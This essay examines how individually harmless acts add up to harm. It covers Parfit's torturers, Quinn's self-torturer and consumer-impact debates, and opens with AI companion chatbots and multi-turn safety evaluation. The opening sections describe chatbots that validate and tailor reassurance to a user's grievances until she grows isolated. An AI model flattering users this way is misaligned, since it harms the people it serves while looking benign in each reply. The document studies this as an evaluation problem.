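# Cumulative harm from many individually harmless interactions, and how it is evaluated over time

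## What is cumulative harm, and how can harmless acts produce it?

Cumulative harm is harm caused by a series of acts together, when no single act seems harmful by itself. Philosophers have mostly discussed it using pollution and thought experiments about pain. More recently, researchers who test AI systems have begun to study it, because people now have long series of conversations with chatbots, while many safety tests cover one reply at a time.

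Suppose a woman who lives alone talks to a chatbot for forty minutes every evening for a year. She often brings up a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot sympathises, offers a plausible reading of what the sister meant, and never writes anything false or cruel. A reviewer could read any of the 365 transcripts and find nothing to object to. By the end of the year she has stopped ringing her sister, sees her friends about half as often as before, and is less happy than she would have been without the chatbot.

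The case is invented, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a similar one in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Over many sessions, the assistant validates the same account and tailors its reassurance to the explanations the user accepts. They say the example illustrates a risk and is not evidence of what happens with every system.

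### Harm as a comparison

Calling the woman "worse off" compares her life with another, usually the one she would otherwise have had. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Accounts of this kind are dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper in which the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues against them.

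The comparison is with how she would have been without the chatbot, not with how she was before. If a bereavement would have made her unhappy that year anyway, she can end the year less happy than she began it without the chatbot having harmed her. The chatbot can also have harmed her even if she ends the year happier, provided she would have been happier still without it.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, examine attempts to extend this test from one event to several. The basic idea is that some events together harm a person when she would have been better off had none of them occurred. Suppose the woman's well-being at the end of the year is 60 on some scale. If any single evening, such as that of 14 March, had not happened, it would still be 60. If none of the 365 evenings had happened, it would be 70. So no single evening harmed her, but the evenings together did.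 These verdicts are consistent because they rest on different comparisons.

Acts can also be harmful individually but beneficial together. Carlson and colleagues describe a man with a terrible headache who takes two pills, when one would have cured him and the second only adds heartburn. If the headache counts as −10 and the heartburn as −2, he is at −2 with both pills, 0 with either one alone, and −10 with neither. Each pill harms him, because without it he would be at 0, but the two together benefit him, because without both he would be at −10. Anyone who asks whether a series of acts is harmful therefore has to specify which acts they are imagining absent.

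Extending the test to groups of events lets in irrelevant events. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, the victim would have been better off without the two shots, but he would also have been better off without the two shots and a blackbird's song, and the song is not part of the harm. The natural repair is to count only groups that contain no smaller group whose absence would also have left him better off. Carlson and colleagues object with a case in which two people inject a man with two substances, each safe alone but lethal when mixed. He would have lived if either injection had been missing, so each injection is a smaller group that passes the test, and the repaired definition implies that the pair does not harm him. Yet the two injections together clearly do harm him. Carlson and colleagues conclude that to harm someone is to affect her well-being negatively, and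 that no comparison with what would have happened fully captures this.

The objection looks strong as a point about what "harm" means, but it is a weaker reason to reject the comparison as a way to measure harm. A researcher who wants to know how a year of chatbot use affected people has little evidence except the difference between users and similar people who did not use chatbots.

Even then, there is more than one possible alternative to compare against. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two: a world without the AI system, and a world in which its makers had designed it more responsibly. It defines a system as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been in either world. In a variant of the earlier example, the woman ends the year at 60 with her chatbot, but would have ended it at 55 with none and at 70 with one that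 sometimes suggested ringing her sister. Her chatbot helped her by the first comparison and harmed her by the second. The second comparison is demanding, because almost any product leaves people worse off than some better version would. Knox and colleagues try to limit this problem by not counting a mere failure to benefit as harm, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the comparison is with a better design.

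### Who acts, and on whom

Cumulative harm can arise from three quite different arrangements of people, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

The case philosophers have discussed most is one in which many agents each act once and the effects fall on the same victim. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's term "accumulative harm" for cases where many people's actions together harm someone, but no single person's action would be enough to cause the harm. For example, the exhaust of many cars can make the air unhealthy even though no single car emits enough to hurt anyone. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) adds the examples of plastic bags and bottled water. Derek Parfit's imagined torturers, who each add an unnoticeable amount to a victim's pain, are another example.

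In other cases, a single agent acts many times on one person. For example, a manager might make one faintly belittling remark to the same employee every morning. The chatbot is another example, if the agent is the company that decides how it replies. Such an agent cannot blame others for the total harm, because it controlled the whole series of acts and could have changed it.

Finally, the person harmed may be the one who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which each of a person's choices seems to serve her concerns well, but together they serve them badly. Its best-known example is Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a pain-inducing device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so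 each increase seems worth the money, but by the highest setting he is rich and in excruciating pain. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. When they eat, for example, one more bite never makes them look fatter, but very many bites do.

The woman's year of evenings combines two of these arrangements. She chooses to open the app each night, as the self-torturer chooses to turn his dial, and a company's system answers her each time. Her case differs from car exhaust, which has many sources and a shared victim, because even a chatbot with ten million users has one supplier and might affect each of them separately.

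The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has tried to solve the puzzle for both individuals and groups by relying on what the two cases have in common. *Collective Doings in Progress and the Attribution Problem* (2024) argues that this approach may work for one person's choices but has limited use for groups, because the two cases differ fundamentally. One difference is that the self-torturer can keep his comfort by stopping at setting 50, whereas a driver who gives up her car breathes much the same air as before.

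### Four ways a total can form

In the simplest case, small harms add up. If a café overcharges a regular customer by 20 cents a day, the customer has lost $50 after 250 visits. No single overcharge is quite harmless, but the customer does not notice it or does not think it worth mentioning.

A threshold works differently, because the early acts may do no harm at all. Suppose a traveller has nine minutes to spare before a train, and a flatmate delays her with questions that take a minute each. Nine questions do no damage. With ten she misses the train, and each question passes the counterfactual test for harm, since without it she would have caught the train. With eleven she also misses it, but no single question makes a difference, because the other ten would have been enough. Carlson and colleagues discuss a similar case in which three people shoot a man, when any two of the shots would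 have killed him and one alone would not even have injured him. When a series of acts crosses a threshold, then, every act is harmful by this test if all of them were needed to cross it, and none is if there were more than enough.

In a third kind of case, earlier acts change the person, so later ones affect her differently. Imagine that a man criticises his partner's cooking at fifty dinners. The first remark annoys her for one minute, the second for two, and so on up to fifty, because each one makes her more sensitive to the next. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 minutes, or about 21 hours, compared with 50 minutes if every remark had annoyed her for one minute. A researcher who tried the remark on someone hearing it for the first time would record one minute and be right about that listener. Li and colleagues have this kind of process in mind when they write that accumulation is "more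 than a count of small failures". For instance, repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and a request may be more persuasive once trust has grown. The order of events also matters, and a later response can undo an earlier mistake. People can also get used to something, so that it bothers them less each time.

The last way is displacement, where the acts do harm by crowding out something better. Somebody watches a forty-minute episode of a series every evening and enjoys it, and on any given evening they had nothing much else to do. Over a year this takes about 243 hours, more than twice the time a weekly two-hour choir practice would have taken. Nothing in the episodes is bad for the viewer, so inspecting them would not reveal a loss. Whether there was one depends on what the viewer would otherwise have done with the time. If they would have watched another series, the episodes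 displaced nothing of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a shorter example from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in which one more second of web surfing never stops anyone from finishing an important memo, but enough seconds do.

All four could apply to the woman's year. Some conversations may leave her a little more resentful. Her sister may put up with eleven months of silence and give up in the twelfth. Steady agreement may make ordinary disagreement harder for her to bear, and the forty minutes may replace time she used to spend ringing people. An evaluator would have to look for different evidence of each.

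### Companion AI and the unit of evaluation

The woman's chatbot is a companion AI, a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Knox and colleagues also define AI companions regardless of the designer's intention, so their definition includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service.

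Estimates of how many people use such systems vary with what the pollster counts. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts use for social, emotional and personal purposes at 27%, including amusement and role-play. The same report found that 31% of those users consider their chatbot a friend. Use may be more common among young people. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion.

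A developer or regulator can test whether such a system is safe by judging each act, reply or conversation by itself, which is called act-level evaluation. Sequence-level evaluation judges the whole series, or judges an act in the context of its series. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish static tests, which examine isolated inputs and outputs, from interactive tests, which follow a conversation as it develops or measure its effect on the user over time. They say a test of single replies can miss harmful behaviour that is "compositional", where each reply looks benign but the repeated pattern causes harm, or "emergent", where the behaviour appears only after several turns.

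A longer transcript does not by itself make an evaluation sequence-level. Li and colleagues point out that a test can contain several turns and still label only the final answer. Reviewers also might not flag the behaviour that matters. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which tested one platform with five user personas, traced most of the harm it found to supportive replies rather than hostile ones. The supportive replies mirrored the user's feelings and so made harmful beliefs seem normal.

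Rules can miss cumulative harm in the same way tests can. California's legal definition of a companion chatbot refers to a relationship over many interactions. But according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, one of the law's safeguards for minors is a reminder to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for forty minutes every evening for a year would probably never see that reminder.

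Evaluators who look at the whole series of interactions risk treating any change in a person as damage. People often ask for advice because they want to change, and a year of conversations might leave someone more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to name a specific bad outcome and then examine how it relates to the use of the system. That relationship can be hard to work out. When a user grows more isolated, the chatbot may have contributed to her isolation, she may have turned to the chatbot because she was isolated, or both.

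The woman's year raises some philosophical questions. If no single evening made any difference to her, how could 365 of them, and did anyone do wrong on a particular evening? Small burdens also add up for people who give help, so does their total ever limit what morality can demand? Other questions need evidence: whether judging one act at a time can detect this kind of harm, how researchers can measure it over months, whether companion AI makes people dependent or weakens their ties with one another, and when small influences fade instead of adding up.

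## Can steps that are each harmless really add up to harm?

If a café overcharges a customer by 20 cents a day, it is easy to see how her small losses add up. Cases in which each step is too small for the victim to notice are harder to understand, because no single step seems to do any harm that could add up.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the best-known examples. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. In the second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

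Parfit adds a third case, the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as bad as after five hundred turns. He presses the button, which has the same effect as a five hundred and first turn. Whether any of these people acts wrongly is a separate question, because the puzzle about harm arises even if no one is to blame.

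### The proof

Number a victim's states by how many turns he has had so far. State 0 is the mild pain he starts with, and state 1,000 is the severe pain at the end. Parfit considers two assumptions that both look reasonable:

(A) Someone's pain cannot become better or worse if he could not possibly notice any difference.

(B) "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains. If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, the first is at least as bad as the third.

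The victim cannot notice the first turn, so by (A) state 0 is at least as bad as state 1. Likewise, state 1 is at least as bad as state 2, so by (B) state 0 is at least as bad as state 2. Repeating this reasoning for the remaining 998 turns implies that state 0 is at least as bad as state 1,000. That is absurd, since state 0 is mild pain and state 1,000 is severe pain, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

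In Parfit's own version of the argument, the small effects are benefits. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, painfully thirsty, and a thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. The men could tell a thousandth of a pint from nothing, so Parfit considers only the pints added after the first hundred. If none of these pints relieves anyone's thirst, a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint. Nor does each donor give one man a full pint, because no man would have gone without if that donor had kept his water.

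The proof does not rely on measuring pains or adding them together. It concerns a case in which no single step seems to make a difference, unlike the case of the traveller, where the flatmate's tenth question clearly does because it makes her miss the train.

### A difference nobody notices

Parfit rejects (A). He thinks a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or wants it to stop more strongly. Someone could mind a pain slightly more without noticing the change, just as people make small mistakes about their other experiences. On this view, every turn of the switch can do a little harm.

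This is harder to accept than a hidden cause. Radiation can give someone cancer many years later without his ever finding out why, but he notices the cancer. In the torturers' case, the pain itself has to get worse without the victim noticing, and many people think a pain is exactly as bad as it feels.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of others, but she objects to this argument for it. She asks how anyone could know that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pain if people can be wrong about how bad their own pain is. The objection would be serious if the only evidence about two neighbouring states were the victim's opinion after trying one and then the other, but there is better evidence.

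*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) responds to a similar puzzle about a person who turns up the current on himself. Tenenbaum and Raffman set out its argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as, for example, "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He might choose the milder description for one setting in 96.3% of trials and the stronger one in 3.7%, while for the next setting the figures might be 96% and 4%. He would not notice this difference by trying each setting once. But he describes the first and last settings very differently, so the frequencies must change between at least one pair of neighbouring settings, and those two settings therefore differ.

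Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) conclude in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that the original description of the case contradicts itself. They count two settings as feeling the same if the person's descriptions of them follow the same distribution. If every setting felt the same as the next in this sense, the last would feel the same as the first, and it plainly does not. This is true however small the steps are. They compare the person to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If the charge rises from zero in tiny steps, one of those steps will still move the reading from 0 to 1.

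Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that neighbouring settings may seem identical because the experience of a setting depends on what came just before it. In their invented example, a person who comes straight from setting 0 calls setting 750 "great pain" 51% of the time and "very great pain" 49% of the time. For setting 751, the percentages are reversed. When he moves directly between 750 and 751, he uses each phrase half the time for both. Comparing the two settings directly therefore shows no difference, while comparing each of them with setting 0 does. Even with the comparison to setting 0, an experimenter would need roughly 5,000 reports on each setting to clearly distinguish a gap between 51% and 49% from chance.

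Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the person cares about these frequencies. He may care only about how he feels now, and the words he would use on other occasions don't change that. They are right that a statistic about how someone describes his pain is not itself a pain. But the victim certainly feels worse at the end of the day than at the start, and anyone who still accepts (A) has to explain how that happened if his pain never got worse at any step.

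### Can harm come from nothing?

The alternative is to keep (A) and reject (B). Each turn then leaves the victim's pain no worse, but a thousand turns make it much worse. Some philosophers have used this idea against theories that judge each act by its own consequences, since such a theory could approve every step towards a disaster. The main evidence for the idea is that neighbouring states feel alike when people compare them directly. Voorhoeve and Binmore, drawing on work by Donald Regan among others, give a reason to distrust that evidence.

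Rejecting (B) also has a serious drawback. If "at least as bad as" is not transitive, nobody can rank the victim's states from least to most painful, because state 0 is at least as bad as state 1, state 1 is at least as bad as state 2, and so on, but state 1,000 is worse than state 0. Parfit also points out that rejecting (B) does not make unnoticeable effects morally unimportant. Someone who rejects (B) still has to admit that the turns together cause great suffering.

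Other arguments for circular rankings, from Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, use examples in which one person's pains vary in intensity and duration. Suppose each pain in a series is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer. Each may seem worse than the one before it, but the series can end with a faint ache that lasts for ages and seems better than the agony at the beginning. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* attributes such judgements to a mental shortcut in which people ignore a difference that looks small and judge by the one that looks large.

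Voorhoeve and Binmore show how the shortcut produces a circle with an example they adapt from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer has three applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

An employer comparing applicants on intelligence and experience ignores any difference of one point. If two applicants differ by more than that on both qualities, he chooses the more intelligent one. He prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, but he prefers Z to X because of Z's intelligence. He ignored a one-point gap in intelligence in each of the first two comparisons, and the two gaps together decide the third. When Tversky's experimental subjects learned that their choices were circular, they typically thought they had made a mistake. This does not prove that circular rankings are always mistaken, but it makes the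 intuitions behind them less convincing.

Another suggestion, which is partly true, is that the harm belongs to the whole series and not to any of its steps. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give one barely perceptible shock to each of a thousand people, with no victim in common. A million people then feel a faint pain for eight hours. If the same million shocks all fall on a thousand people, those people are in agony for eight hours. So the harm depends on how the shocks combine, and nobody could discover it by studying one shock alone.

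But each shock may still make its victim slightly worse off than he was after the earlier ones. Anyone who says that the series is harmful but that *no* step leaves the victim worse off than the step before is rejecting (B) again.

### Is it vague which step does the harm?

The proof resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually does. Elson explains in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that both main groups of theories about vagueness hold that the claim "one grain never makes the difference" is false. One group holds that it is indeterminate which grain makes the difference, and the other that a particular grain does but we do not know which. Similarly, "no turn makes the pain worse" can be false even if nobody can point to a turn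 that does.

Vagueness explains well why no single turn seems to take the victim from mild to severe pain, since "severe" has no sharp boundary. It is less helpful with (A), which is about whether one pain is *worse* than another. A bath at 31 degrees is warmer than one at 30, even though nobody would call one tepid and the other hot.

The best solution therefore seems to be to reject (A) and use vagueness to explain why nobody can say how much harm a particular turn did. On this view, steps that *seem* harmless can add up to harm, but steps that really leave the victim no worse off than the step before cannot, unless "no worse off than" is not transitive.

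### What should the self-torturer do?

A person can know that some unnoticeable steps do harm and still not know when to stop taking them. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who earns $10,000 for each permanent step up a dial that controls his pain. He cannot tell neighbouring settings apart, even after trying out different ones beforehand. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. So he prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the pain need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it will never stop.

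It seems obvious that he should take some of the money and stop well before the end. But suppose he is at setting 300 with $3 million. Setting 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000, so why stop there? And if taking the next step is always reasonable, what has he done wrong if he reaches 1,000?

One answer is that some of the steps do him more harm than good, even though they don't seem to. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs $10 million, and the harms and benefits of the steps can be added up, at least one step must do him more harm than good. According to Arntzenius and McCarthy, if he changes how often he describes his pain in particular ways, he should treat that as a change in the pain he should expect. On their view, he should go on from setting 300 only if the extra money is worth the extra expected pain.

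Elson defends a similar view with a simple model. Each step brings 5 units of benefit, and the total harm from the pain, in the same units, is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The step from 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of harm and is worth taking, while the step from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9 and is not. Real pains and preferences are less exact, so although going on becomes a mistake at some step, it is vague which step that is.

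Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this approach gives odd results elsewhere. Suppose every cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. The standard theory then appears to tell her to smoke either every cigarette or none, because each is equally worthwhile. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. A defender of the theory could reply by asking what has changed by the time she quits, if the next cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk.

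Their other objection concerns a man called Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at one of the self-torturer's later settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his pain undetectably worse. Surely he may accept, even if the self-torturer ought to stop at that level of pain. But if each choice is judged on its own, it is hard to see why the two men should choose differently. One could reply that the self-torturer is already rich, so the money means less to him than to Barry. But Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the payments could get larger at each step to offset this.

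Voorhoeve and Binmore propose that the self-torturer compare each setting with 0 rather than with its neighbours, in an order that keeps similar settings apart. Each setting's price is the amount of money that would make him indifferent between it and 0. He might want $60,000 to give up the chance of moving to setting 11, which comes with $110,000 and very little pain. He might pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, even though it comes with $7.49 million. Setting 11 is then better than setting 749, and the best setting is the one with the highest price. If he is already at 300, he should continue only if a later setting has a higher price than 300 does.

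This advice helps him rule out most of the dial. It is less useful for choosing between 300 and 301, since he probably has no idea whether their prices should differ. Any method that gives each setting a single number will produce a ranking without circles, so getting such a ranking here is not evidence that his original preferences were mistaken. Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that he may get different answers if he starts from a different setting. They advise him to review the judgements that conflict and decide which he trusts more.

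### Plans and vague projects

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he planned to stop at 300, he should stop there even though 301 looks better. The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a reason to keep to the plan. If the self-torturer breaks it once, he can expect to keep breaking his plans until he reaches 1,000 and regrets it.

But it is unclear why he should expect that. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind and stops at 26. She has more money and feels no difference, so it is hard to see what was irrational about changing her mind. White raises the more basic problem that a man who never made a plan could drift all the way to 1,000 without breaking one, and he has clearly gone wrong too.

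Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the self-torturer's mistake in the whole pattern of choices. They say the self-torturer has two "vague projects", making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. Writing a book is also a vague project, because the writer has to spend enough time on it but doesn't have to be at her desk at any particular minute. Someone who needs to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops on the route has to stop at the last one, but the self-torturer never reaches a point where stopping is required.

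At setting 300, he may stop if he has an acceptable combination of money and pain, but he may also go on, because rationality requires only that he end up with an acceptable combination. If he goes to 1,000, his choices are irrational as a whole, although none is irrational by itself. This also explains why Barry, who faces a single offer rather than a series, can take the money.

But the self-torturer gets the same permission to continue at setting 301 and at every setting after that. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people often manage to stop in time without a rule that tells them when. Elson objects that a blurred boundary is no reason to give up the rule of choosing the best option at each step. He describes a shepherd who wants to build a cairn before nightfall but would rather watch television first. If a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and he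 has ten hours, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he has to start, but he can still start too late.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had argued that the self-torturer's case is different because he is asking whether a small increase in pain is worth the money, not which pain is the last bearable one. But "worth the money" can also be vague, so Elson seems to be right that some step may be a mistake even if nobody can identify it. Elson's point still does not give the self-torturer a way to find that step.

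White suggests judging his choices by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start, whether or not he made one. On this view, he can stop at 300 if a reasonable plan would have ended there, and he should not go beyond the point where every reasonable plan would have ended. This explains what the man without a plan did wrong, but it may be vague which plans are reasonable.

In her later work on the puzzle, Chrisoula Andreou builds on the fact that people sort outcomes into categories such as "good" and "terrible" as well as comparing them in pairs. Even if the self-torturer's preferences are circular, he should not end up with a terrible outcome when he could have had a good one. At setting 300, he may continue as long as the next setting is still in the best category available. But these categories also have vague boundaries, so he cannot be sure which setting is the last good one.

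He can see that he should stop early without knowing exactly where that point is. He would miss out on $500,000 by stopping 50 settings too soon, whereas the extra pain from stopping 50 settings too late would last the rest of his life.

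## Is each act in a harmful series wrong?

The self-torturer hurts only himself. When the steps hurt other people, whoever takes them can excuse each one as too small to matter. One of Parfit's torturers can say that his victims would have suffered just as much if he had stayed at home, and people who pollute, overfish or buy badly made goods can say something similar.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that the wind scatters their poison across the country. Nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule more or less affects nobody's health, but several thousand make people ill. So each owner can say that nobody would have been healthier if he had stopped polluting.

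This defence is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. They object to the pollution because of its results, yet by their own test no owner seems to have done wrong. Other theories can condemn some acts that make no difference. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) points out that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the others would have hurt him just as badly. But buying a T-shirt does not obviously violate anyone's rights, so the defence is a problem for more than one theory.

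Kagan rejects dividing the total harm by the number of people who caused it and holding each responsible for a share. He uses a kind of example that comes from Parfit, in which five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth was right to join in even if he could instead have saved someone else, who died because he didn't. But his joining in saved no additional lives, since the other four would have saved all 25 without him.

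### Wrong as one of a set

Parfit replies that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He supports this with a case in which two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same person at the same moment. Neither gunman's shot changed whether the victim died, but both gunmen surely did wrong.

The example gives less support than it seems to. Each gunman was trying to kill the man and fired a shot that was enough to kill him. A factory owner isn't trying to make anyone ill, and his one molecule would be harmless by itself.

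Parfit also has to say which set counts, because a set can include acts that had nothing to do with the harm, as the case of the gunmen and the blackbird showed. He adds that people need not refrain from acting if the acts do no harm in total, or if the harm will happen anyway. Spiekermann reports an objection from Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka, who argue that Parfit has to identify the least harmful set to say how many acts are too many. But if one act more or less never makes a difference, no set is better than the same set with one act added.

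In practice, people often don't know which other acts belong to the set. Shrader-Frechette gives the example of US nuclear tests, which exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of veterans or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths. When she wrote in 1987, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants struggled to prove that enough exposures had occurred to cause the damage. She prefers to ask whether an act increased someone's risk, which does not require tracing every other cause of the harm.

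Another question is why being a member of the set should matter morally when the member contributes nothing useful. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren propose that people participate in a group's harm or benefit simply by adding to whatever produces it, such as the poison in the air. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) tests this idea with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter, and $15.25 still buys three bars. On their view, adding the quarter would make him a participant, but it is hard to see any moral reason for him to add it.

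In a similar case about harm, villains are flooding a canal to drown a man. A rescuer who wades in raises the water very slightly, but that doesn't make her one of the people drowning him. Nefsky seems right that adding to the total is not enough, so if the factory owner does wrong, the explanation must involve what his pollution does or might do.

### One chicken in 25

Kagan answers that each act *might* make a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which leads to 25 more chickens being raised and killed. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of 1,000 would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting 1,000 chickens. Kagan assumes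 that a chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it, so he concludes that the customer should not buy one.

Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether she is the 25th to buy. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered only one if any of the 50 customers had bought something else. If it sells 67, he orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so nobody made a difference, including the 50th customer. A customer's chance of making a difference is 1 in 25 because one in every 25 possible totals is a multiple of 25. Kagan accepts that if a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens, the effect on chickens would give her no reason not to buy the 67th.

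Budolfson objects that people usually know more about a supply chain than this calculation assumes. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that buying one shirt causes Richard to print about one more, on average. But there is almost no chance that Richard will sell exactly 18,001 shirts, so the expected effect of buying one is close to zero.

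Budolfson thinks real supply chains also have enough slack to absorb one person's choices. Some meat expires and ends up in dog food, for example, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, whatever the price of beef. The average effect of a purchase can then be large even though the expected effect of one more purchase is tiny.

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, adds that a producer may not cut production by as much as sales have fallen. If a farm sells 1,000 fewer chickens than it planned, it might look for new buyers and cut production by only 300. A 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing 300 chickens spares 0.3 of a chicken on average. That could still be a reason not to buy one, but a weaker one than Kagan's.

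Norcross, who has defended a calculation like Kagan's, argues that these attacks fail. Slack can make the expected effect larger as well as smaller. Suppose Richard's total sales were equally likely to be any number from 17,001 to 19,000. A customer would then have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of exactly 18,001 buyers and causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so buying one shirt would lead him to print 2.5 more on average. A customer who knows only that there is slack somewhere can't conclude that a purchase has no effect, because that also depends on how close sales are to the threshold. Budolfson is right that we need facts about the market to establish Kagan's figure of one chicken, but we would also need them to establish a figure of zero.

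Budolfson also notices an odd consequence of excusing people whose purchases have no effect. Farmers could make it acceptable to buy their meat by breeding more animals and wasting them, until no single customer could affect how many were bred. The animals would suffer even more, but consequentialists would have less reason to object to buying the meat.

### What if no step is a trigger?

Kagan's calculation requires that some act could make a difference. He argues that this is true even of the torture machine. Somewhere between setting 0 and setting 1,000, the victim must start saying he is in pain, and Kagan thinks the two neighbouring settings where his answer changes must feel different.

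Nefsky rejected this inference in an earlier reply to Kagan, and Spiekermann agrees with her. They think a victim who says that setting 401 feels just like setting 400, but that he is in pain only at 401, need not be mistaken, because whether a setting feels like the last one and whether it is painful are different questions. Kagan, like Voorhoeve and Binmore, allows that the difference between two settings might appear only when the victim compares each with a third. If some presses of the button make the victim more likely to describe his state as worse, and those descriptions reflect how he feels, a torturer who presses it risks real harm.

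It may also be indeterminate whether a particular number of contributions does harm at all. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that even then, people have a reason not to make a harm more secure. Suppose 600 torturers have pressed their buttons, and the victim would still be in agony if 200 of them had not. After one more press, he would still be in agony if 201 had not. The extra press makes his agony a little harder to prevent, even if he feels no worse.

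Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference. In her version of Parfit's water cart, people add pints of water to a cart for thirsty men, and each pint gives every man only about one extra drop. Adding a pint makes progress towards relieving the men if they might still go thirsty because too few people give water, but it is superfluous if a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart anyway. People can help to cause harm in the same way, so a torturer might contribute to a victim's agony even if nobody could feel the effect of his single button press.

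*What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives bad results in some cases, and that even if people have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one she identifies. It is hard to see why the progress matters. If the pint has some chance of relieving someone's thirst, expected benefit already explains why a person should give it. If it has no chance, every man will be just as thirsty either way, and a thirsty donor could reasonably ask why he shouldn't drink it himself.

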